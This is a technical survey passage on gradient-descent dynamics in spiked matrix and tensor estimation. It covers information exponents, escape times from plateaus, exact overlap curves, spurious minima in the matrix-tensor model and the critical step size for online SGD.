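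The theorem as printed allows any step size c with n/M ≪ c ≪ √(n/M). The upper limit is the noise condition derived above. The lower limit is too low for exponents k ≥ 2, because a run with c barely above n/M covers little more than one unit of flow time and cannot escape. The proof uses a stronger condition, that cM/n far exceeds n^((k−2)/2), or log n when k = 2. For k ≥ 3, the negative result covers steps up to order √(n/M), but for c of order one the argument excludes success only up to about n^(k/2) samples. The theorem does not rule out success with such large steps, although the shrinkage from rescaling makes it unlikely.

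The exponent can change abruptly between problems that look alike. In a single-index model, each input a is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers, and its label is y = f(⟨a, v⟩) plus noise, with a known function f. For f(s) = s³ and squared loss, the population loss is

30 − 18m − 12m³

plus a constant, so the exponent is 1. For f(s) = s³ − 3s it is 12 − 12m³ plus a constant, and the exponent is 3. Subtracting 3s removes exactly the linear part that the algorithm could have detected from a random start. At m = 0.01 the slope of the loss falls from about 18 to 0.0036, and the number of samples rises from roughly n to roughly n². (Ben Arous and colleagues give n^(3/2) log n for this example, which is weaker than their own theorem.) In general the exponent is the index of the first non-zero coefficient, after the constant, when f is written in Hermite polynomials. These are s, s²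 − 1, s³ − 3s and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other for Gaussian input.

Extra data can lower the exponent. If every observation contains both a spiked matrix and a spiked tensor with the same spike, the sum of the two losses has exponent 2. The matrix then supplies the early drift, so the tensor's slow start no longer matters.

### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues divide a run into a search phase, which lasts until the overlap reaches a fixed value, and a descent phase, which takes it from there to nearly one. In the descent phase, the path closely follows gradient descent on the population loss, and every run looks much the same. In the search phase, the accumulated noise can be as large as the overlap, so no such approximation holds. The proof only bounds the overlap from below, by half its initial value plus a fixed fraction of the accumulated drift. This gives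 the order of magnitude of the escape time, but not the time of any particular run.

In their simulations with n = 3,000, four runs from random starts with f(s) = s³ − 3s, each with 90 million samples, left the plateau at visibly different times. Runs from a warm start at m = 0.5, with the same function and with f(s) = s², all converged quickly and stayed close to the predicted curve, with only 1.5 million samples available.

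For exponents of 2 or more, the search uses nearly all the samples. The theorem bounds the descent by a constant times n samples if the step constant c is of order one. If the run keeps the small step needed for the search, the descent takes on the order of n/c samples. In the example with k = 3, n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 98 million samples, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 1.8 million more. Increasing the step once the overlap is visible would shorten the descent further. With or without that increase, the search's share of the samples tends to one as n grows, but for matrices the remaining share shrinks only as 1/log n.

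Online SGD can leave the search phase and still not fully recover the signal when the function used for fitting differs from the one that produced the labels. For example, the population loss can then be −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. This loss has exponent 2, so online SGD leaves the search phase after about n samples, up to logarithms. It then settles near m = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which minimizes the loss, and stays there for any polynomial number of steps.

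### Later refinements of the exponent

The information exponent describes online SGD on a given loss, and other algorithms can do better on the same data. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, recount that smoothing the loss reduces the requirement for single-index models from about n^(k−1) samples to n^(k/2). They also define a generative exponent k*, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. About n^(k*/2) samples, or order n if that is larger, are enough for an efficient method, and they prove that two broad classes of efficient algorithm cannot succeed with fewer, in one case under a standard conjecture. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the generative exponent of a polynomial is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, so s³ − 3s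 is hard for online SGD but not for every efficient method.

Plain gradient steps can sometimes exploit this, for instance by using each sample twice. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that the number of samples needed then depends on the size of the first step on each sample. If that step is large enough, the generative exponent determines the number, which returns to n^(k−1) as the step shrinks. For ordinary one-pass SGD, the original lower bound of roughly n^(k−1) steps still holds, and *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends it to SGD without the rescaling to a sphere.

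## 2018 to 2026: gradient dynamics when one noisy dataset is reused

In online SGD, the noise is independent from step to step, so much of it averages out. When an algorithm reuses one dataset, the noise is the same at every step, so the errors build up in the same directions and the estimate fits the noise as well as the spike. However, the algorithm can go over the data as often as necessary, so getting through a plateau takes more computing time but no more data.

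### Gradient flow on a fixed matrix

For a matrix, gradient flow has an explicit solution. Average all the samples, make the result symmetric, and rescale it so that the eigenvalues of the noise fill the interval from −2 to 2. The dataset is then one matrix

Y = λvvᵀ + H,

where H is the noise. Here λ is the strength of the spike after rescaling, which is S√(2/n) on the common scale. For n = 10,000, λ = 1 corresponds to S ≈ 71 and λ = 2 to S ≈ 141, or 20,000 samples of unit strength.

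Gradient flow that increases ½xᵀYx on the unit sphere obeys

dx/dt = Yx − (xᵀYx)x,

where the last term only keeps the length at one. The solution is e^(tY)x(0), rescaled to length one. In other words, the flow multiplies the part of x along each eigenvector by e^(tμ), where μ is the eigenvalue, and then rescales. Everything depends on the eigenvalues of Y and on how the start divides among the eigenvectors.

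By random matrix theory, almost all eigenvalues follow Wigner's semicircle law for large n, with density √(4 − s²)/(2π) for eigenvalues s between −2 and 2. If λ is above 1, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and lies at λ + 1/λ, and its eigenvector u has squared overlap 1 − 1/λ² with the spike v. If λ is below 1, no eigenvalue separates, and the leading eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to v. This change at λ = 1 is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

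Now take λ > 1 and a random start. The start's component along u is z/√n, where z is approximately standard normal. Before rescaling, its square has grown to e^(2t(λ+1/λ))z²/n by time t. The squares of all the other components add up to A(2t), where A(t) is the average of e^(ts) over the semicircle law. This average equals I₁(2t)/t, with I₁ a modified Bessel function. A natural end for the plateau is the moment when the two amounts are equal, since half of the squared length of x then lies along u. For large t, A(2t) is close to e^(4t)/(10t^(3/2)). Taking logarithms and using λ + 1/λ − 2 = (λ − 1)²/λ gives

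2t(λ − 1)²/λ = log n − 2 log|z| − (3/2) log t − 2.3.

To leading order, then,

t ≈ λ log n / (2(λ − 1)²).

The term (3/2) log t is a correction for the edge of the noise spectrum. Few eigenvalues lie close to 2, so the noise has less influence than it would if they were all there. The correction to the right-hand side grows only like log log n, but it has a large effect at realistic sizes. The table gives escape times for z = 1.

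| λ | Final overlap | n = 10,000: leading formula | n = 10,000: with correction | n = 1,000,000: leading formula | n = 1,000,000: with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 28 | 10 | 41 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 138 | 28 | 207 | 75 |

At λ = 2 and n = 10,000, the full equation reduces to t + 1.5 log t = 6.9, so t ≈ 4.6. Gradient descent with a step of 0.1 reaches this time after 46 multiplications by Y. The overlap with the spike is then 0.61. An unlucky start with |z| = 0.1 takes 8.3 units of time, as long as a typical start at n = 1,000,000.

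Without noise, the leading formula would be log n/(2λ), so the noise lengthens the plateau by a factor of (λ/(λ − 1))², which is 4 at λ = 2 and 36 at λ = 1.2. This happens because xᵀYx is about 2 once x has fitted the noise, and the rescaling shrinks the overlap at that rate, while the noise adds only 1/λ to the overlap's growth rate.

The training loss is misleading in this setting because it can fall while the estimate barely improves. At λ = 2 and n = 10,000, xᵀYx rises from 0 to 1.3 by t = 1, over half its final value of 2.5. The overlap is still only about 0.05, so nearly all of the improvement is fitted noise. The population loss, by contrast, can stay flat while the estimate improves.

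Whether x ends near v or −v is also partly random, because it depends on the sign of the start's overlap with u rather than with v. At λ = 2, these two overlaps have opposite signs in one out of six random starts.

Below λ = 1, the run still reduces the loss, but it converges to an eigenvector determined almost entirely by noise. The largest eigenvalues are only about n^(−2/3) apart, so full convergence takes time of order n^(2/3). From a random start, the overlap with the signal stays negligible throughout.

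### Exact curves from a warm start

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Rank-One Matrix Estimation*, proved a formula for the entire overlap curve of this flow. The noise entries need not be Gaussian, as long as they have mean zero, variance one (off the diagonal) and finite moments. The start must have a fixed overlap α with the spike as n grows. Their formula contains double integrals, but it simplifies to

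m(t) = αF(t) / √(α²F(2t) + (1 − α²)A(2t)),

F(t) = e^((λ+1/λ)t) [1 − (1/λ)∫₀ᵗ e^(−(λ+1/λ)s) A(s) ds].

Here F(t) is the limit of vᵀe^(tY)v, and A is the same average over the noise eigenvalues as before. (Bodin and Macris use λ² as their signal parameter and λt as their time.)

For λ > 1 the overlap tends to √(1 − 1/λ²), with the sign of α. It always approaches this value from above, and the excess shrinks like t^(−3/2)e^(−(λ−1)²t/λ). The overlap can therefore peak well before the run converges. With λ = √2 and α = 0.5, it rises to about 0.77 near t = 1.7 and then settles at 0.71. This happens because v is spread over many eigenvectors of Y. A warm start contains a little of v along each of them, and the flow amplifies all those with large eigenvalues before it converges to u.

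Early stopping helps even more when the signal is weak. At λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the overlap rises to 0.65 at about t = 1 and then decays like (2/πt)^(1/4), so it is still 0.28 at t = 100. Below λ = 1 it decays faster, like t^(−3/4). Information in the starting point is therefore useful for a while even where the data alone could never reveal the spike, but running the flow to convergence destroys that information.

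Bodin and Macris also found that the curve stays near zero for longer as α gets smaller. Their theorem does not extend to random starts, because if α is zero in the limit, so is the overlap at every fixed time. Inserting α = 1/√n into the formula gives roughly the right escape time, but the formula leaves out the chance overlap between u and the part of the start perpendicular to v, which is as large as α.

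Without noise, the overlap obeys a single differential equation. Reusing the data keeps the noise matrix H fixed, so the overlap's rate of change involves vᵀHx, whose own rate of change involves vᵀH²x, and so on without end. A finite list of summary statistics is therefore no longer enough. Bodin and Macris handle the whole sequence at once with a generating function, which gives rise to the Bessel functions.

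### Injected noise and rectangular data

Liang, Sen and Sur (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Langevin Dynamics in Spiked Matrix Models*, added random motion to the same problem. The estimate moves under the matrix, a confining force that limits its length, and Brownian noise of variance 1/β per unit of time. Their first theorem shows that the overlap curve converges, as n grows, to the solution of a closed pair of integral equations. Their second gives the limit for late times. For Gaussian noise with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, λ > 1 and a warm start, the squared overlap tends to

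(1 − 1/(2β(λ² + 1))) (1 − 1/λ²)

as long as the first factor is positive, and to zero otherwise.

The first factor comes from the injected noise, which keeps adding to the directions that the flow shrinks. The second is the loss from noise in the data, which running longer cannot remove. At λ = 2 the final overlap is 0.87 without injected noise, 0.82 for 1/β = 1 and 0.61 for 1/β = 5. From 1/β = 10 on it is zero, although the matrix still has a separate eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the spike. The threshold of 10 is specific to this confining force, under which x grows longer when the leading eigenvalue is larger. One sentence in the paper describes the overlap as increasing with 1/β, which contradicts the formula.

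As in Bodin and Macris, the limit is zero if the initial overlap vanishes with n. Liang and colleagues note that their approach does not seem suited to random starts. Existing methods for random starts give bounds but not sharp curves.

Real datasets are often rectangular, with one row per variable and one column per observation. Zhuang and Song (2026), in *Gradient Descent Dynamics of Rank-One Matrix Denoising*, study a p × n matrix equal to λu*v*ᵀ plus independent noise of variance 1/n, where u* and v* are unknown unit vectors. Gradient flow updates an estimate of each. Their first theorem proves that the overlaps between the estimates and the true vectors converge, uniformly over any fixed period, to explicit curves that depend only on λ, the ratio a = p/n and the two initial overlaps. Zhuang and Song also bound the distance between gradient flow and gradient descent with a small finite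 step, so the results carry over to the algorithm people use in practice.

The paper's second theorem gives the overlaps at the end of the run. If λ is below a^(1/4), both overlaps tend to zero. Above that threshold, the squared overlap tends to (1 − a/λ⁴)/(1 + a/λ²) for the left vector and (1 − a/λ⁴)/(1 + 1/λ²) for the right one. These are the values for the leading singular vectors of the data.

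The simulations use p = 900 and n = 1,200, which puts the threshold at 0.93, and the initial overlaps are about 0.32 and 0.14. With λ = 1.5, both overlaps rise to their predicted limits of about 0.80 and 0.77, while with λ = 0.3 they decay towards zero. The simulated curves stay close to the theory in both cases, though less so for the weak signal.

Having two vectors creates a way to stall that a symmetric matrix lacks. Let α_u and α_v be the initial overlaps. The sign of the result is that of

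α_u/√(λ² + a) + α_v/√(λ² + 1),

and if this sum is zero, the flow learns nothing even above the threshold. The two estimates then push in opposite directions along the leading pair of singular vectors, and the pushes cancel. With a = 0.5, λ = 1.5 and α_v = 0.4, this happens at α_u ≈ −0.37. (A legend in the paper gives −0.14, which does not satisfy the condition.) The loss levels off where x has fitted only noise, about 0.29 above its minimum. Starts near this value take longer to converge. In a finite matrix the cancellation would be inexact by about 1/√n, so even an exactly balanced start should behave like a random one and escape after a time of order log n.

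### Why noise in a tensor creates traps

The critical points of xᵀYx on the sphere are the eigenvectors of Y, of which there are only n pairs. The loss falls in some direction from every pair except the leading one, so noise can slow gradient flow on a matrix but can't trap it in a spurious local minimum.

Unlike matrices, tensors can give the loss many local minima even when they contain only noise. At a unit vector x that is a critical point of the loss, the curvature is the sum of a random matrix and a constant shift proportional to how well x fits the noise. The random matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues. If the fit is good enough, the shift outweighs all the negative ones and x is a local minimum. In units where the fit at a typical x has standard deviation 1/√n, the fit must exceed 2√((k−1)/k). For k = 2 this threshold is √2, the best fit that any x achieves, so only the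 leading eigenvector is a local minimum. For k = 3 it is 1.63, and exponentially many critical points have a better fit than that. Nearly all of them have almost no overlap with the spike.

### Success and failure with a single noisy tensor

The signal strength determines whether these minima matter. From here on, λ for tensors means S/√n, the usual scale for one tensor. Ben Arous and colleagues (2018) proved that plain gradient methods succeed from random starts above S = n^((k−1)/2), or λ = n^((k−2)/2). Success means that the overlap passes 1 − ε in a time that does not grow with n, and then stays above that level. In *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization*, Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2026) find that recovering the strongest of several spikes takes no more samples than recovering a single spike, up to an arbitrarily small power of n, if the strongest exceeds the next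 by a large enough constant factor.

The proof separates three forces on the overlap. For Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature β, and leaving out random fluctuations,

dm/dt = βkλ m^(k−1)(1 − m²) − m + (pull of the data noise towards v).

The first term is the drift from the signal. The second, −m, comes from the injected random motion, which carries x back towards zero overlap. The third is hard to control because x depends on the same noise that pushes it. Ben Arous and colleagues show that, from a random start, this third term stays at about 1/√n for any fixed length of time. Above the threshold, the signal drift is already larger than this initially, so x aligns with the spike before the noise has much effect.

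The threshold comes from comparing the first two terms. The signal outweighs the random motion if βkλm^(k−2) > 1. At m = 1/√n this means λ > n^((k−2)/2)/(βk), or λ > 33 for k = 3, β = 1 and n = 10,000.

Below that level, Langevin dynamics fails from a random start even if the data contain no noise. The overlap has to cross a barrier between the region near zero, which holds most of the sphere, and the region where the signal dominates. For k = 3 and β = 1, the barrier height is the maximum of n(m²/2 − λm³), or n/(54λ²), and the crossing time grows roughly as the exponential of this height. At n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the height is 185, so a crossing is practically impossible. At λ = 10, where the best known efficient methods begin to work, the height is 1.9. The asymptotic difference between the two kinds of method would therefore be hard to see in a simulation of this size.

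The negative result is weaker when the data contain noise. Ben Arous and colleagues prove failure for starts drawn from the Gibbs distribution of the noise, in which x already favours directions that fit the noise but is independent of the spike. From such a start, for small ε > 0, the overlap stays below about n^(−1/2+ε) for at least e^(cn^ε) units of time, where c is a positive constant. This distribution is close to uniform at high temperature, which is the main support for their conjecture that uniform starts fail too. Das and Schramm still described failure from uniform starts as a conjecture in October 2026.

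Ben Arous and colleagues show that a few special starts with overlap of only about 1/√n lead to the spike quickly even when λ is far below the threshold, as long as it exceeds some constant. At those points the noise happens to push x towards v. Any proof that random starts fail therefore has to show that such points are rare.

None of the failure results covers gradient flow. Gradient flow has no random motion, so the term −m is absent, and without noise in the data it would reach the spike from any start with positive overlap in a time of about n^((k−2)/2)/λ. If it fails below the threshold, the noise in the data must be responsible. A rough comparison of times suggests why the threshold should be the same. Gradient flow takes about one unit of time to descend far into the noise, and it must reach the spike sooner than that to succeed, which requires λ > n^((k−2)/2).

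### A matrix and a tensor with the same spike

In the pure tensor problem, the signal is weak where the bad minima are, so it is hard to tell whether the weak signal or the minima cause a stall. Physicists studied a model that separates these causes. The data consist of a matrix with noise variance Δ₂ and a tensor of order k with noise variance Δ_k, and both contain the same spike. In the matrix formulas above, this corresponds to λ = 1/√Δ₂, so the matrix alone reveals the spike if Δ₂ < 1. The tensor's signal is of order √n on the common scale, much too weak for gradient methods that start at random. Near zero overlap, the matrix supplies a drift proportional to m, and the tensor contributes mostly bad minima.

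The dynamics of this model have a closed description for large n. With Q(m) = m²/(2Δ₂) + m^k/(kΔ_k), the overlap under gradient flow obeys

dm/dt = −μ(t)m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) m(s) ds.

The number μ(t) keeps the length of x fixed. C(t,s) is the inner product of the estimates at time t and an earlier time s, and R(t,s) is the response of the estimate at time t to a small push at time s. Both have their own equations. The integral is a memory term, which would be absent with fresh samples. It appears because the noise is the same at every time, so the algorithm's earlier positions already depend on the noise that affects it at time t.

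Physicists call these the CHSCK equations, after Crisanti, Horner, Sommers, Cugliandolo and Kurchan, who developed them for magnetic materials called spin glasses. Mathematicians have proved them for closely related models without a spike. For the matrix-tensor model, the derivation is heuristic and the solutions are numerical.

In *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference* (2018), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues solved the version for Langevin dynamics. With Δ₂ = 0.7, k = 3 and an initial overlap of 10⁻⁴, lowering the noise in the tensor improved the final overlap, as expected, but the time to reach it grew sharply and seemed to diverge at a positive noise level. Approximate message passing on the same data got faster as the noise fell.

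They fitted a power law to the time taken to reach half the final overlap, and used the fit to estimate where that time diverges. Message passing succeeds for every Δ₂ below 1. By their heuristic formula, Langevin dynamics with k = 3 also requires Δ₂ < √(Δ₃/2). (One caption inverts this fraction.) For Δ₂ = 0.7, the formula predicts that Langevin dynamics starts to fail when Δ₃ falls to 0.98.

In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) examined whether the failures of gradient flow coincide with the presence of bad minima. They counted minima with the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of critical points of a random function, and started the flow from an overlap of 10⁻¹⁰. The table lists the values of 1/Δ₂ above which each outcome occurs for k = 3, so a lower value means a weaker matrix signal is enough.

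| What happens above this value of 1/Δ₂ | Δ₃ = 4 | Δ₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing for maximum likelihood finds the spike | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| Gradient flow finds the spike (extrapolated from numerical solutions) | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| Bad minima disappear | 1.57 | 2.57 |

The number of bad minima is a poor guide to convergence time. Gradient flow works in a range where exponentially many bad minima exist, and it slows down considerably even when the matrix signal is still strong enough to remove them all.

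### How the flow avoids bad minima

Within months, *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation based on which minima the flow reaches. Bad minima occur over a range of loss values and are most numerous at the highest loss. These highest minima are only just stable, since their smallest curvature is close to zero. A flow from a random start reaches this level first and stays there, so it never reaches the deeper, more stable minima.

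The signal adds one special direction to the curvature at these points. Its strength relative to the random part is

θ = Q″(0)/√Q″(1) = (1/Δ₂)/√(1/Δ₂ + (k−1)/Δ_k).

Once θ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue of the Hessian separates from the others, as in the BBP transition. Because the smallest eigenvalue was already close to zero, the separated one is immediately negative, and the minimum becomes a saddle with a descent direction towards the spike. An eigenvalue also separates at deeper minima, but it remains positive because the curvature there is larger, so they are still minima. The flow still escapes because it never reaches these deeper minima.

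Setting θ = 1 gives a formula for the threshold:

(1/Δ₂)² = 1/Δ₂ + (k−1)/Δ_k.

For k = 3, the formula gives 1/Δ₂ = 2.00 at Δ₃ = 1 and 1.37 at Δ₃ = 4, close to the extrapolated values of 1.97 and 1.35. As Δ₃ grows, the tensor becomes uninformative and the formula approaches the matrix threshold, Δ₂ = 1.

The same condition follows from the equation for the overlap m. If m is still tiny at late times, μ(t) approaches 2√Q″(1) and the memory term contributes √Q″(1) times m. The overlap can then grow only if Q″(0) + √Q″(1) − 2√Q″(1) is positive, which means θ > 1. The agreement between two quite different calculations is good evidence for the threshold formula, but neither calculation is rigorous, and the formula remains a conjecture.

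Numerical solutions at Δ₃ = 1 show the plateau. For 1/Δ₂ = 1.5 and 1.9, the loss reaches the level of the barely stable minima and stays there. For 1/Δ₂ = 2.3 and 2.7, it levels off close to the same value, then drops to the global minimum. Simulations of the flow at n = 65,535 agree well with the equations.

The curvature also suggests how long the plateau lasts. The negative eigenvalue at the saddles has size √Q″(1)(θ − 1)²/θ, which is the matrix expression (λ − 1)²/λ with θ in place of λ and a different unit of time. At Δ₃ = 1, the growth rate is 0.022 for 1/Δ₂ = 2.3 and 0.105 for 2.7, so growth from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 175 and 37 units of time, respectively. These estimates are rough because they leave out the initial descent and the correction from the spectral edge, which was large for matrices. The flow is slow even at 2.7, where no bad minima are left, because the former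 minima have become saddles with only one descending direction, along which the curvature is small.

*High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, a 2023 review, presents the model as a lesson for machine learning, where researchers often attribute the success of gradient descent to the absence of bad minima. (The review also points out that at the weakest signals the loss has no minimum associated with the spike at all.)

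### Weak signal or trapping

For the pure tensor problem, the level of the threshold does not distinguish between the two explanations, random motion and bad minima. Das and Schramm point out that the signal overcomes random motion once the overlap exceeds about λ^(−1/(k−2)), and studies of the landscape find bad minima only at overlaps below the same level. A start therefore faces both problems below this level and neither above it. Das and Schramm's method averages a hot run to obtain a better start, so it is consistent with either explanation.

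The best evidence that the weak signal is the obstacle comes from a generalisation by Ben Arous and colleagues, which keeps the noise and its exponentially many minima but replaces the signal m^k by a power that need not be an integer. If the power is below 2, Langevin dynamics reaches a positive overlap from a random start at some constant λ independent of n. If the power is above 2, their guarantee requires λ to grow with n. The two cases differ in the signal's curvature near m = 0, which becomes infinite in the first and vanishes in the second. Both have the same bad minima, so the minima cannot be the reason the required λ grows as a power of n.

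The strongest evidence for trapping is the effect of tensor noise in the matrix-tensor model. Lowering that noise strengthens the signal at every positive overlap, so if a weak signal were the obstacle, convergence should get faster or at worst stay the same. In the numerical solutions, convergence instead slows and then fails as the noise falls. Message passing succeeds on the same data, so the data contain enough information to recover the signal. The landscape gets worse because the loss gives a less noisy tensor more weight, which deepens the bad minima.

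The two explanations therefore account for different effects. For k ≥ 3, the weak signal near zero overlap accounts for the power of n in the threshold. When a matrix or some other source supplies an early drift, that power disappears, and trapping determines how strong the drift must be and how long the plateau lasts. Gradient flow on a pure tensor below the threshold remains unresolved. The signal there is too weak to raise the overlap quickly but would eventually do so without noise, so a proof of failure would have to show that the noise keeps the flow trapped.

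## 2022: limiting equations for gradient descent with a constant step size

When each step uses a fresh sample, a few numbers can again describe a run of gradient descent. Saad and Solla derived equations for such numbers in student networks in 1995, and Wang and colleagues did so for online PCA in 2017. In 2022, Ben Arous and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many models and applies to both random and warm starts. The theorem also shows where the critical step size comes from.

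### What the theorem requires

Let u(x) = (u₁(x), …, u_q(x)) be the summary statistics, where q stays fixed as n grows. For the spiked model they are m and r². The loss on one sample is the sum of the population loss Φ and a remainder H, which averages to zero at every x. The gradient noise is ∇H.

The first conditions are size limits that only have to hold while the summary statistics stay in a bounded region. There, ∇Φ must remain bounded, and the length of the gradient noise must be at most of order 1/√δ, which is √n for a step size δ = c/n. The statistics must also be smooth. Overlaps and squared lengths easily meet these conditions. The overlap can also be multiplied by a factor of up to √n, which makes it possible to study a random start.

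The second condition is that the equations close, meaning that the mean and covariance of the change in u over one step depend on x only through u, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. In the spiked model, the pair (m, r²) meets this condition, but m alone does not when the length of x can change, because two guesses with the same overlap but different lengths move differently.

Under these conditions, with time t equal to δ times the number of steps, u(t) converges in distribution to the solution of

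du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dB.

Here h is the average rate of change, Σ is the covariance of the random changes, and B is Brownian motion. This equation is called the effective dynamics. If Σ = 0, it is an ordinary differential equation and only the starting point is random; otherwise it is a stochastic differential equation. The theorem covers any fixed interval of t, which corresponds to a fixed multiple of 1/δ steps.

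### Separating the average change from the noise

The proof begins with a second-order Taylor expansion of one step. Since x moves by −δ(∇Φ + ∇H), a statistic u changes by

−δ⟨∇Φ + ∇H, ∇u⟩ + (δ²/2)⟨∇Φ + ∇H, ∇²u (∇Φ + ∇H)⟩,

plus third-order terms. Averaging over the new sample removes every term that contains ∇H only once. With V for the covariance matrix of ∇H, this leaves

−δ⟨∇Φ, ∇u⟩ + (δ²/2) tr(V∇²u) + (δ²/2)⟨∇Φ, ∇²u ∇Φ⟩.

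The size conditions ensure that the last term adds up to at most order √δ over 1/δ steps, and the same is true of the third-order terms. Both disappear in the limit. (For m and r² there are no third-order terms, because the third derivatives are zero.)

The rest of each change is its deviation from the average. These deviations have mean zero whatever happened earlier in the run, so their sum is a martingale. For the overlap, the deviation in one step is −δ⟨∇H, v⟩, with a variance of order δ². Over 1/δ steps the variances add up to order δ, which tends to zero, so the overlap's limit is an ordinary differential equation. Magnifying the overlap by √n multiplies the total variance by n. When δ = c/n, this total stays of order one, so the magnified overlap of the same run has a stochastic limit.

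To finish the proof, Ben Arous and colleagues bound the average fourth power of the change in u between times s and t by a constant times (t − s)². This bound rules out jumps and guarantees that limiting paths exist. Because the functions h and Σ vary smoothly enough, they determine the limit uniquely.

### The critical step size

Dividing the average change by δ gives the rate of change per unit of t, which has two parts. The first, −⟨∇Φ, ∇u⟩, is the rate under gradient flow on the population loss, and the second, (δ/2) tr(V∇²u), is the corrector. The trace of V is the average squared length of the gradient noise, which is of order n in the spiked model, so the corrector for r² is of order δn.

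If δ is much smaller than 1/n, the corrector vanishes and the statistics follow gradient flow on the population loss, but each unit of time requires more samples. At n = 10,000, a step of n^(−3/2) requires a million samples per unit of time, compared with 10,000 for a step of 1/n. At δ = c/n, the corrector has a finite, nonzero limit. If δ is much larger than 1/n, the corrector grows without bound and the limit may not exist. The 1/n scale depends on how the loss and the noise are normalised.

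Earlier that year, *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) had split the update in the same way, into a "learning" term and a "variance" term. With noisy labels, they found that the variance term vanishes for step sizes below the critical scale, and the error above the label noise can reach zero. At the critical scale, the error levels off at a value related to the noise. They also call this a plateau, but the error stays there until the end of the run.

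### The equations for a spiked matrix or tensor

In the spiked model, the squared length of x is R² = m² + r², and the population loss is −2λm^k + R^(2k) plus a constant. The slope of this loss in the direction of v gives the equation for the overlap m. This equation has no corrector because m is linear in x, so its second derivative is zero.

Without noise, the loss shrinks the part of x perpendicular to v at the relative rate 2kR^(2(k−1)), so r² falls at the rate 4k r²R^(2(k−1)). Noise has the opposite effect. The random part of a step is nearly perpendicular to both x and v, so by Pythagoras it adds about δ²‖∇H‖² to r². Each coordinate of ∇H has variance close to 4kR^(2(k−1)), which makes ‖∇H‖² about 4knR^(2(k−1)). With δ = c/n, a single step adds 4kc²R^(2(k−1))/n. One unit of time has n/c steps, so the corrector is 4kcR^(2(k−1)). The result is

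dm/dt = 2m(λk m^(k−2) − kR^(2(k−1))),

dr²/dt = −4kR^(2(k−1))(r² − c).

The second equation drives r² towards c, where noise lengthens x as fast as the shrinkage shortens it. For a matrix with n = 10,000, c = 1 and a guess of length one, each step adds a noise vector of length 0.028, which increases r² by 0.0008. Over 10,000 steps, this would increase r² by 8 if nothing shrank x. The same noise changes the overlap by about 0.0003 per step, but in either direction, so the changes mostly cancel. Without drift, they would total about 0.03 after 10,000 steps.

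Unlike in Oja's rule, noise thus affects the overlap only indirectly in this limit. The noise makes x longer, and the term −2kR^(2(k−1))m then reduces the overlap more strongly.

The equation for r² also gives the early change in the loss due to length alone. A random start with independent coordinates of variance 1/n has r² close to 1. For a matrix with c = 0.5, r² first falls to 0.5, which lowers the population loss (without its constant) from 1 to 0.25. With c = 2, r² rises to 2 and the loss increases from 1 to 4.

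### Matrices: a threshold at λ = c

For k = 2, the equation for the overlap is dm/dt = 4m(λ − R²). The point x = 0 is a fixed point of the dynamics, but an unstable one, since noise lengthens any small guess. The uninformative fixed point that matters is m = 0, r² = c. Near it the overlap obeys

dm/dt = 4(λ − c)m,

so the point is stable if λ < c and unstable if λ > c. Above the threshold there are also two stable fixed points, at

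m = ±√(λ − c), r² = c.

Here R² = λ, and the squared cosine of the angle between x and the spike is m²/R² = 1 − c/λ. When λ = 2 and c = 1, m = 1 and the cosine is 0.71, an angle of 45°. Reducing c to 0.1 raises the cosine to 0.97. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated both sides of the threshold, at λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.2, with n = 1,500, c = 1 and 15,000 steps. The runs behaved as the theory predicts.

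The loss is a poor measure of this solution's quality. At λ = 2 and c = 1, the final loss, excluding its constant term, is 0, the same as for the estimate x = 0. The decrease in loss from pointing towards the spike exactly offsets the increase from the extra length.

### Two thresholds with different meanings

The change at λ = c resembles the BBP transition for a fixed dataset. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered that transition for covariance matrices of complex Gaussian data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, later gave a formula for much more general noise. Let G(z) be the average of 1/(z − s) over the noise eigenvalues s, and let b be the upper edge of their range. A spike of strength θ produces a separate eigenvalue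 if θ > 1/G(b). For the semicircle law on [−2, 2], G(2) = 1, so the threshold is θ = 1. Above it, the squared overlap is 1 − 1/θ².

The strength θ refers to the whole dataset, after averaging and rescaling, while λ in the SGD equations refers to one sample. With M samples,

θ = λ√(2M/n),

so the leading eigenvector reveals a spike of any strength λ once M exceeds n/(2λ²). More data cannot move the SGD threshold in the same way. At λ = 0.5, c = 1 and n = 10,000, the eigenvector of the averaged data begins to work at 20,000 samples. Online SGD on the same stream stays at the uninformative point for any fixed multiple of n samples, and the remedy is to reduce c below 0.5.

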